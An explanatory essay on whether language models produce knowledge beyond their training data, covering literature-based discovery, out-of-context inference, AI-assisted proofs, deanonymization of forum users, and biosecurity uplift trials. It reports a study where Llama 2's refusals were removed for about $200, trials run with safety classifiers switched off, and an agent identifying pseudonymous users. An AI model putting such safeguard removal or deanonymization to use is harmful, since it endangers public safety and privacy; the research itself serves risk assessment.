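### Four kinds of output

Suppose someone asks a model about a chemical compound. Its answer can relate to the public record in four ways:

- Repeated: a source gives the answer, such as the compound's boiling point.
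- Combined: several sources each hold a part. One paper reports that the compound blocks an enzyme, another that blocking this enzyme lowers blood pressure, and the model suggests that the compound might lower blood pressure.
- Derived: the answer follows from the sources by calculation or proof, as a molecule's weight follows from its formula.
- Unmeasured: the answer depends on a measurement that nobody has made and that nothing on record bears on, such as the weight of the sample now lying on a particular chemist's bench.

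The data processing inequality rules out a better-than-chance answer only in the unmeasured case, where I(θ; D) is zero. I(θ; W) is then zero too, so consulting the model doesn't change any probability. In the other cases, either the data already bear on the answer or the answer is a mathematical truth, with no entropy to reduce, so the inequality doesn't rule out the model giving it.

For many questions, the sources contain some evidence but not the answer. Even if nobody has tested a compound for toxicity, published results on similar compounds are some evidence, and the theorem limits how accurate a prediction based on them can be. Suppose again that the hidden coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. A reader who sees one toss should guess "fair" after tails and "two-headed" after heads, and will be right 75% of the time. A model trained only on that toss cannot do better, however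 large it is. Seeing a second toss raises the limit to 87.5%.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that language models cannot produce scientific data beyond their training distribution. It dates every item of training data and uses those dates to define a "Past Information Boundary". The argument is mostly right about measurements, since a model can predict next year's experiment only as well as earlier results allow. It would be wrong if extended to everything missing from the training data, because combining known facts and deriving conclusions from them require no new measurements.

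### Undiscovered public knowledge

People were combining published findings to reach new conclusions long before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two groups of medical papers that did not cite each other. One group reported that fish oil helps blood flow more easily and makes platelets, the cells that start clots, less likely to clump. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, tend to have thick blood and clumping platelets. Together the papers implied that fish oil might help these patients, which nobody had proposed. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge".

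A trial soon followed, and Swanson's *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) cited it as support for the hypothesis. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), describes 32 patients who took either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time in the cold before an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

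The samples are small. The report gives p = 0.05 for the difference between 5 of 11 and 1 of 9, but an exact calculation from those counts gives about a 12% chance of a gap at least that large, in that direction, if there were no real difference. So Swanson found a hypothesis in the library that was worth testing and perhaps half right, but finding that out required cold-water tests on patients.

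The no-new-information argument implies that Swanson added nothing, because a reader with both groups of papers and unlimited time could already have reached his conclusion. But no one treating Raynaud's patients was in that position. Pretraining exposes one model to both groups of papers, but whether the model connects them is an empirical question.

### Facts inferred from scattered hints

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with facts they had hidden themselves. They worried that a developer might remove from the training data every page that states a dangerous fact but leave hints that imply it.

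In the main experiment, the hidden fact was the identity of a city. The researchers gave Paris a label such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on questions about its distance and direction from known cities. One distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one. Several circles cross at a single point, so the documents together identify Paris although none does so alone. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not just pick a neighbour, and they added noise to the distances. They hid five cities in total and used about 5,000 training examples for each.

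They then asked the model what City 50337 was. The question contained no distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also use the fact when asked what people eat there, giving the right dish an average probability of 57% when the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries.

Four other tasks followed the same plan:

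| Task | What the model trained on | What it had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single tosses | Whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | 22 of 24 trained models leaned the right way |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | A definition of each function | Succeeded on most simple functions, struggled with harder ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two functions, with no names | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the comparison score |
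| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin task is the clearest evidence that the model pooled many documents. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, and no training document contained more than a few.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closed, and OpenAI has not published their pretraining data. That matters less than usual here because the researchers invented the labels, and the link between "City 50337" and Paris existed nowhere outside the experiment. The researchers compared the two models on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. They also repeated the parity task on Llama 3, whose weights Meta has released, and got similar results.

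Treutlein and colleagues tested an easier case than the one that worried them. Their fine-tuning data contained only hints, whereas hints about a real secret would be scattered among billions of irrelevant pages. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the far more complex inferences that a dangerous fact would require.

Later studies have extended the result. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, then asked them which chatbot had written a set of sample replies. GPT-4o could do this, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews stranger cases, such as a model trained only to give nineteenth-century names for birds that then behaved in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. No training document told it to do that, but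 the model had inferred what sort of character to play rather than discovered a fact about the world.

A follow-up, *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), found in five models that the mechanism behind correct inferences also produces false ones. Roughly, a model trained on examples where two things occur together will predict the second wherever the first appears. If the two things are living in Paris and speaking French, the inference is usually sound. But if several Parisians in the training data happen to keep bees, the model may state that a new Parisian keeps bees too. Neither statement would be in the sources, so the fact that a statement is new doesn't show that it is true.

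There is less evidence from fully open models. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) used two of them, Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B, which have about a billion weights each. Once a model had learned how a set of things fall into categories, it could take a few examples in the prompt that gave some of them a new property and extend that property to others in the same category. When the prompt kept supplying examples of a different grouping, the model eventually followed that grouping instead. This is inference beyond the text, but a much smaller step than identifying Paris from distances.

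### Personal details from public posts

People reveal things about themselves without stating them. Someone who complains about a particular tram line and mentions a school reunion lets readers narrow down the writer's city and age.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well nine language models could infer personal details from comments on Reddit, a discussion site. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the data covered 520 profiles, for which human labellers had recorded eight details, including age, occupation, income and birthplace. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time (the survey gives 84.6%). For 51 of the labels, the humans had needed the name of the forum (one was devoted to Houston, for example), but GPT-4 inferred many of these labels from the comments alone.

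GPT-4, a closed model, scored highest, but Llama, an open-weight model, was also tested. The models were less accurate on the profiles that people had also found harder. The survey concludes that the risk is not unique to language models, which mainly speed up what a person could do.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) had GPT-4 build whole profiles of Reddit users and attach a confidence score to each guess. Accuracy rose from 85% to 100% as confidence increased. Accuracy here means agreement with human judgement, however, and a person reading the same comments can make the same mistakes as the model.

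A person's name is harder to infer, but the answer can be checked more reliably. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, which show their real names and careers. The researchers had a language model summarise each person's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people correctly, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. In nearly all the remaining cases it declined to answer.

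Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours. They point out that people who link their accounts to LinkedIn are easier to identify than most users of pseudonyms. In a test on real, partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agent made nine identifications that the researchers judged correct.

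Every clue was public, but no source stated the connection between the account and the person. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues and that what has changed is the cost. In a second experiment, which suggests how large that change is at scale, they tried to link Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, with the threshold set so that 99% of the matches made would be correct. An older method without language models linked 0.1% of the accounts, and the new method with them linked 45.1%.

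The agent relied on live web pages as well as its weights, so a downloaded model with no internet connection could not do the same. The team also withheld its prompts and tools to prevent misuse, so it is hard to say how well an open-weight model would do in the agent's place. Others have shown much weaker results with simple public methods. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained basic classifiers on Reddit comments and detected statistically significant traces of legally protected traits, more reliably in some forums than in others. Detecting these traces falls far short of identifying a person by name, but it confirms that fairly crude software can find clues in the text.

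### Proofs and software flaws

Derivation gives the strongest evidence that a model can state something new, because a computer can check the result.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he found it with Claude, guiding the approach at first but falling far behind the model by the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day, and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both that version and a later one of 76,000 lines.

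The hypothesis appeared in thousands of books, but none contained a proof, which mathematicians had sought for 167 years. However, the shortest proof adds almost no information in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short program could have found it by checking every possible Lean file in order of length, although the search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

OpenAI's October results are individually less famous, but they give a rough idea of the success rate. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, about one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project,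 which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof invents a completely new construction. Someone might still call this recombination, since every proof uses known methods, but if a construction that surprises the leading specialists counts as recombination, so does most of human mathematics. An earlier, more modest result was also judged to be recombination. Anthropic (2026), in a February research roundup, described how an OpenAI model had simplified a formula in particle physics, and credited the kind of pattern-spotting that language models do best. Humans had chosen that problem and done most of the physics.

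For lesser-known problems, novelty is harder to establish than correctness, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it has already been published. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that the model had found existing solutions in papers he had not known about. Finding them was useful, but the answers count as repeated under the classification above.

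All these models were closed, and some were unreleased. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data, so the results don't show what a model can do with public data alone. Unpublished material, such as solutions that mathematicians wrote for pay, could have helped the models find a proof. But the theorem's truth doesn't depend on that material, and checking the proof requires only the axioms and Lean.

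The closest open-weight result from the previous year is more modest. DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025 and reported that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems are hard, but they are meant for gifted teenagers, and people had already solved them. Raschka's general measure of the lag is little help in estimating this gap, because some of the proofs came from models that the public could not use. The best evidence for fully open models is still on the scale of the letter puzzles described earlier.

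Finding flaws in public software is another case of derivation, because anyone can read the code, yet a flaw may go unnoticed for years. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, some of them decades old. Developers can usually check such a finding easily by running the program and seeing whether it misbehaves.

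The training data probably didn't describe any flaw that the software's own developers had missed. Epoch AI gave the open-weight GLM-5.3 an easier task, because its test started from published fixes instead of untouched code.

### Was the hypothesis already in print?

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and a dispute over Google's AI co-scientist shows how much that matters. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system, in which several language models propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. The models are versions of Google's Gemini, whose weights Google has not released.

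One test concerned stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which are found inside bacteria and travel between them with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. A cf-PICI builds its own head but has no tail. The question was how the same cf-PICIs had reached very different species of bacteria.

José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had already found in the laboratory that cf-PICIs reach new hosts by taking tails from many different phages. They chose this question for Google's AI co-scientist because they had considered the topic for over ten years and had recent unpublished results, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025)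 reports that the results were unpublished because of a pending patent, and that the system received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. The system's top-ranked hypothesis was the correct mechanism, as Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*.

The BBC said, in a story that Slashdot reposted, that the answer took two days and that the hypothesis "had not been published anywhere else". Critics soon pointed to a paper by the same group, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023), *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), relaying the critic David Gerard, says that the system had been given this paper and that the paper contained a version of the hypothesis. Gerard also says that drugs the system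 suggested for liver fibrosis had already been studied for that use.

Taking the hypothesis apart shows why both sides had a case.

| Part of the hypothesis | In print before the test? |
|---|---|
| cf-PICIs build their own heads | Yes, in 2023 |
| They need only tails from phages | Yes, in 2023 |
| They occur in widely different bacteria | Yes, in 2023 |
| They use tails from phages other than their usual helpers, and so cross between species | No |

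In 2023 the researchers assumed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. Later work showed that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He and colleagues, 2025), which finally reported the laboratory work, presents the idea as a step from the group's earlier study. It says that, having found cf-PICIs in many hosts, they wondered whether the heads could join tails from other phages. Penadés has agreed that the pieces were all published separately and says that the system put them together.

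The commentary *ay ay ay ai* defends the test on the ground that the conclusion was not public, although the inputs were. That seems correct. The result was a combination, like Swanson's, and a fairly short one, because three of the four parts were in a single paper whose title nearly reveals the conclusion. The system may even have had an advantage because it didn't start from the researchers' assumption about where the tails come from.

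It is less clear how impressive this was. The team took ten years to reach a confirmed finding, while the system took two days to reach a guess, and much of the team's time went on experiments that the system did not do. The question was also well aimed, because people who knew the answer had written it. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, but described the Google study as more of a showcase.

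A hypothesis that got less attention may be a better candidate for novelty. Penadés said that all five of the top suggestions made sense, and that the team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. In the forum thread *sparks of original thought*, one commenter offers this as proof of original thinking, while another replies that the main hypothesis came from material the system had been given. Nobody in the thread knows whether the unfamiliar one did too, and someone outside the team may already have thought of it.

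Google DeepMind (2026) published its latest work on the system in Nature in May 2026 and began offering it to individual researchers, still through a Google tool. Outsiders cannot search Gemini's training data for an earlier version of a hypothesis. They can partly do this with Ai2's Olmo models, using a tool called OLMoTrace that finds passages in the training data that match an answer word for word. The tool will miss an idea expressed in other words.

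### Models that stop in 1930

One way around the problem is to ask a model for something discovered after all its training text was written. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to forget recent events does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is indirectly connected to the question. So several groups have trained "vintage" models from scratch on old text.

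*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Willison (2026), in a piece also titled *Introducing talkie*, reports that anyone may download and reuse the weights, and that the base model's training text is out of copyright in the United States. The developers had not released the training data as of April 2026, though Willison hoped they would. The base model is still close to the case that the no-new-information argument describes, but the chat version is not, because its developers used two Claude models to grade it and to help write practice conversations.

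Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie, a model that knew nothing of digital computers, could learn to program. The prompt contained a few working functions in Python, a modern programming language, and talkie solved some new problems when given 100 attempts at each. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands inverse functions. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example in the prompt. Versions trained on the modern web did far better, partly because the web is full of code. The vintage models' scores rose slowly with model size.

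The prompt introduced the model to Python, so the weights did not have to contain anything from after 1930. The weights supplied a general grasp of language and procedure that carried over to a subject none of the sources mentions. This is more than repetition, but far less than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

It is hard to keep later information out of a training set, even one meant to contain only old texts. Reprints of old books may include modern introductions, and library records may give wrong dates. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed, and the current version has information about the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and treats a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign of a possible leak. It notes that a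 correct answer about an earlier event may also come from a modern account. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* is a smaller model trained on old physics texts. According to its page, the standard version includes some later material.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed the most ambitious test of this kind, which is to train a model on text up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A pass would be convincing only if the training set were very clean, since a single later textbook could supply the answer. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far weaker than those now proving theorems, so its failure would be little evidence of what today's models could do with the same sources.

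## Does a model help people more than the internet does?

A model might state things that appear in none of its sources and still be of little use to someone with a search engine. LeCun's remark that people can get the same material from Google is about that person, and researchers can test it by giving people a task, letting all of them use the internet, and randomly choosing half to have a model as well. Both groups can then use the public data that is still online, so if the model adds nothing in practice, they should do about equally well.

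The people without a model are the control group. Picking them at random matters because people who choose to use a model may differ from people who don't, for instance by being better with computers. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual meaning of "uplift" as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. The work can be useful or harmful, and the change can be for the worse, for example when a user loses hours looking for a reference the model invented.

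A trial like this directly measures what people can find and do, which is all that the claim about Google concerns. It does not show why a model helps. The model may have supplied a fact that is no longer online, or led its user in a minute to a page that the control group would have found in a week. Equal results also would not show that the weights contain no new information, because something other than a lack of facts may have held people back.

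### A study without a control group

For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to biology graduate students, for a hackathon. The participants pretended to be terrorists who wanted a dangerous virus. The researchers told them to make that aim obvious in their questions, so that a model with working safeguards would refuse.

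Each participant could search the web and questioned two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model with 70 billion weights. One was Meta's own version, and the other was a copy that outside developers had altered so that it no longer refused and that the researchers had trained further on virology papers. Meta's version almost always refused to help, while the altered copy nearly always tried. Nobody gathered all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close.

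Since every participant had both models, the study measured how much Meta's refusals held people back, not how much either model helped beyond a search engine. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn made a similar but broader complaint about a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. Apart from statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see, the paper's only evidence was one experiment without a control group.

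Critics also objected to how Gopal's team filled gaps in what participants found. Whenever participants missed a key piece of information, the researchers asked the altered model for it themselves, and it could answer each time. They reported that the model could take a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, but doing that already requires a good deal of biology knowledge.

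The most useful criticism came from *Public Weights?*, a personal blog post by a colleague at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where several of the researchers worked. The post distinguishes the claim that publishing weights lets other people remove the safeguards from the claim that a model without safeguards already helps someone obtain a dangerous virus. The blogger thought the study had shown the first claim fairly well. Altering the model had cost about $200, while training it had cost several million dollars. To test the second claim, the blogger wanted a follow-up that included a group with no model, and guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse. A prediction market put the chance of that result at only 17%. In online discussions, members of Gopal's team agreed that without such a group the study could not establish that current open models raised the risk from non-experts.

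Gopal and colleagues respond to the objection that everything was already online. They do not claim that models provide information people could not get elsewhere. They argue that a model lets people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, because it simplifies the material and saves them from searching many pages, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. This argument is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how people with a model will differ from people without one, and the hackathon could not test it because every participant had a model.

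### The studies of 2024

Two studies with control groups appeared in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had a dozen teams of three play malicious groups planning an attack. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". This is probably the report that LeCun cited to TIME.

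With so few teams, one unusually good team could shift the result. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, an online post, highlights the researchers' own caveat that the method is sensitive to who is on each team. The researchers wanted any repeat to involve more people and more models.

OpenAI's study, published within a week of RAND's, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. OpenAI randomly gave some participants the internet alone and the rest the internet plus GPT-4, and judges scored their written answers. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4 than with the internet alone, by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could explain both.

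Both studies evaluated written answers and used models that are now far out of date. They were good evidence against alarm in early 2024, but they provide little evidence about what a person could do in a laboratory or about the models people can download today.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Together, the tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject.

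The study randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the control group. The control group could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. Software blocked their access to every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. The model group could use the same sources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These were all closed models, and the companies had switched off the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

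The researchers gave participants goals but no methods, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered this outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more favorable one later.

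Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table gives the differences for this outcome and for each task, with 95% confidence intervals. An interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The ratio is the success rate with models divided by the success rate without, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Difference in success, percentage points | Ratio of success rates |
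|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

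Every interval for the ratio includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, with 68.8% succeeding with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the interval for the ratio ran from 1.02 to 1.63, which excludes 1. That is some evidence of a real effect, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and because leaving out people who attended fewer sessions can upset the balance created by random assignment.

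The models seem to have helped people get started and work faster. The group with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner (interval 1 to 11 days) and needed fewer attempts. The researchers divided the four tasks after the measuring exercise into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

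The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, models made success 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, with an 86% probability that the true ratio is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than for drawing conclusions from this one.

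### What the null result rules out

The main result does not show that models are useless to novices. The researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and chose the number of participants based on those rates. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that only nine people succeeded, and two or three more successes in either group would have substantially changed the comparison.

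Hong and colleagues calculated how often a trial of this size would detect a real effect. Five successes in 76 is a rate of 6.6%, or odds of 5 to 71. If models doubled those odds, which would matter a great deal to anyone worried about misuse, the success rate would rise to about 12%, and the trial would detect the change only 36% of the time. If models tripled the odds, the rate would rise to about 17%, and the trial would detect the change 73% of the time.

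The trial is evidence against a very large effect. The researchers had planned for a gain of 21.6 percentage points on the core tasks, but the top of the interval is 6.9. This makes it less likely that a chatbot from 2025 could turn a typical student into a competent virologist within eight weeks.

Some details suggest why the gain was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn how healthy cells look, or how to keep a sample clean, from a video than from text. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, so people with models first requested materials sooner but asked for the right ones at about the same rate as the control group. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture to one. Between the second and eighth weeks, people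 with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them grew more confident that a model would have helped.

Over half of the control group learned to grow cells from public material alone, though the researchers had expected this to be hard without a teacher. LeCun was largely right about that task, at least for these students. Nearly everyone failed the harder tasks, with or without a model, so they may have lacked practice or time as much as information.

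The trial also left out parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would have made success less likely. On the other hand, they could not study or use models outside the sessions. Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, so people can download models that are stronger, on Raschka's general measure, than any the participants used. The trial did not test how much more those would help.

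### Questions answered at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result for work done on a computer. They used eight sets of biology tasks, from multiple-choice questions to programming problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds worked through the questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience worked on the longer problems, usually one each, either with or without models.

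The headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is a ratio of odds, and it overstates the change in accuracy, which rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times its starting level. The two figures are consistent, since an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The gain is large by either measure, and the interval for the odds ratio is far from 1.

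The average hides large differences between tasks, as these scores out of 1 show.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Questions on disease-causing organisms | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| One programming problem | 0.17 | 0.78 | – |
| Long virology problem | 0.58 | 0.53 | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which the study had expert scores. The experts worked under tighter limits, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not mean that the novices had become better virologists. On most tasks, the best model working alone outscored people using models, which suggests that people often overruled good answers or asked poor questions.

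The long virology problem is the only one of the eight sets where models brought no gain, and the most relevant to the no-new-information argument. Zhang's team had given every participant the published paper on which the problem was based. They suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because participants had to read the right source but not find it. If so, models help with that kind of problem mainly by finding the right public document, which the claim about Google assumes people can do for themselves. People with a search engine scored 0.05 on the practical virology questions, for which they were given no paper.

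That explanation is still a guess. The models did not have the paper and had to find suitable sources themselves. They also refused some requests, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants. A fair test would use the same problem with and without the paper.

The study has other weaknesses. Six of the eight question sets depended on the same ten people, and some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. A few found questions from two public tests online, with the answers. But these problems could hardly explain a gap as wide as the one on the virology questions, so models helped these people answer hard biology questions that they could not answer with a search engine.

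*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two trials and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work, which fits both results. The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong's data don't confirm this. Earlier experience made no clear difference to how much the models helped participants grow cells, but nearly all of them had very little experience.

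Other trials have been much smaller. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's internal trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Some earlier studies of this kind had only eight to ten participants. Hong and colleagues say that earlier hands-on laboratory studies were rare and either had at most ten participants or gave them little time to work.

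The debate is about open-weight models, but most of this evidence is not.

| Study | Models | Control group with internet only? |
|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2, open-weight | No |
| RAND, 2024 | Not named | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4, closed | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | All closed | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Closed, as far as the paper's text names them | Yes |

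How much a person gains from a conversation depends on how good the model is and whether it answers, not on where the weights are stored. Hong's participants used closed models with the safety classifiers off, which is roughly what an open-weight model of the same ability would offer. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. But applying these results to open-weight models is still an inference, and a trial with a current one would test it directly.

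### Taking facts out of the weights

Trials with people do not show how much of a model's help comes from facts stored in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied this by changing the training data. They built several models with 6.9 billion weights, training each from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents related to dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications.

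The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The stricter version removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The milder version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small language model trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology. This reduced the share removed in the final stage to 5%. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

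The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless, but people who can answer them are more likely to know dangerous things too. It is easy to score above chance on such tests without knowing the answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

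The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the ordinary version, they scored above chance but clearly below the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading. At this scale, filtering could remove a narrow body of knowledge from the weights and leave nearly everything else in place.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subjects. These models resisted relearning the material much better than models that had learned it and then had safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

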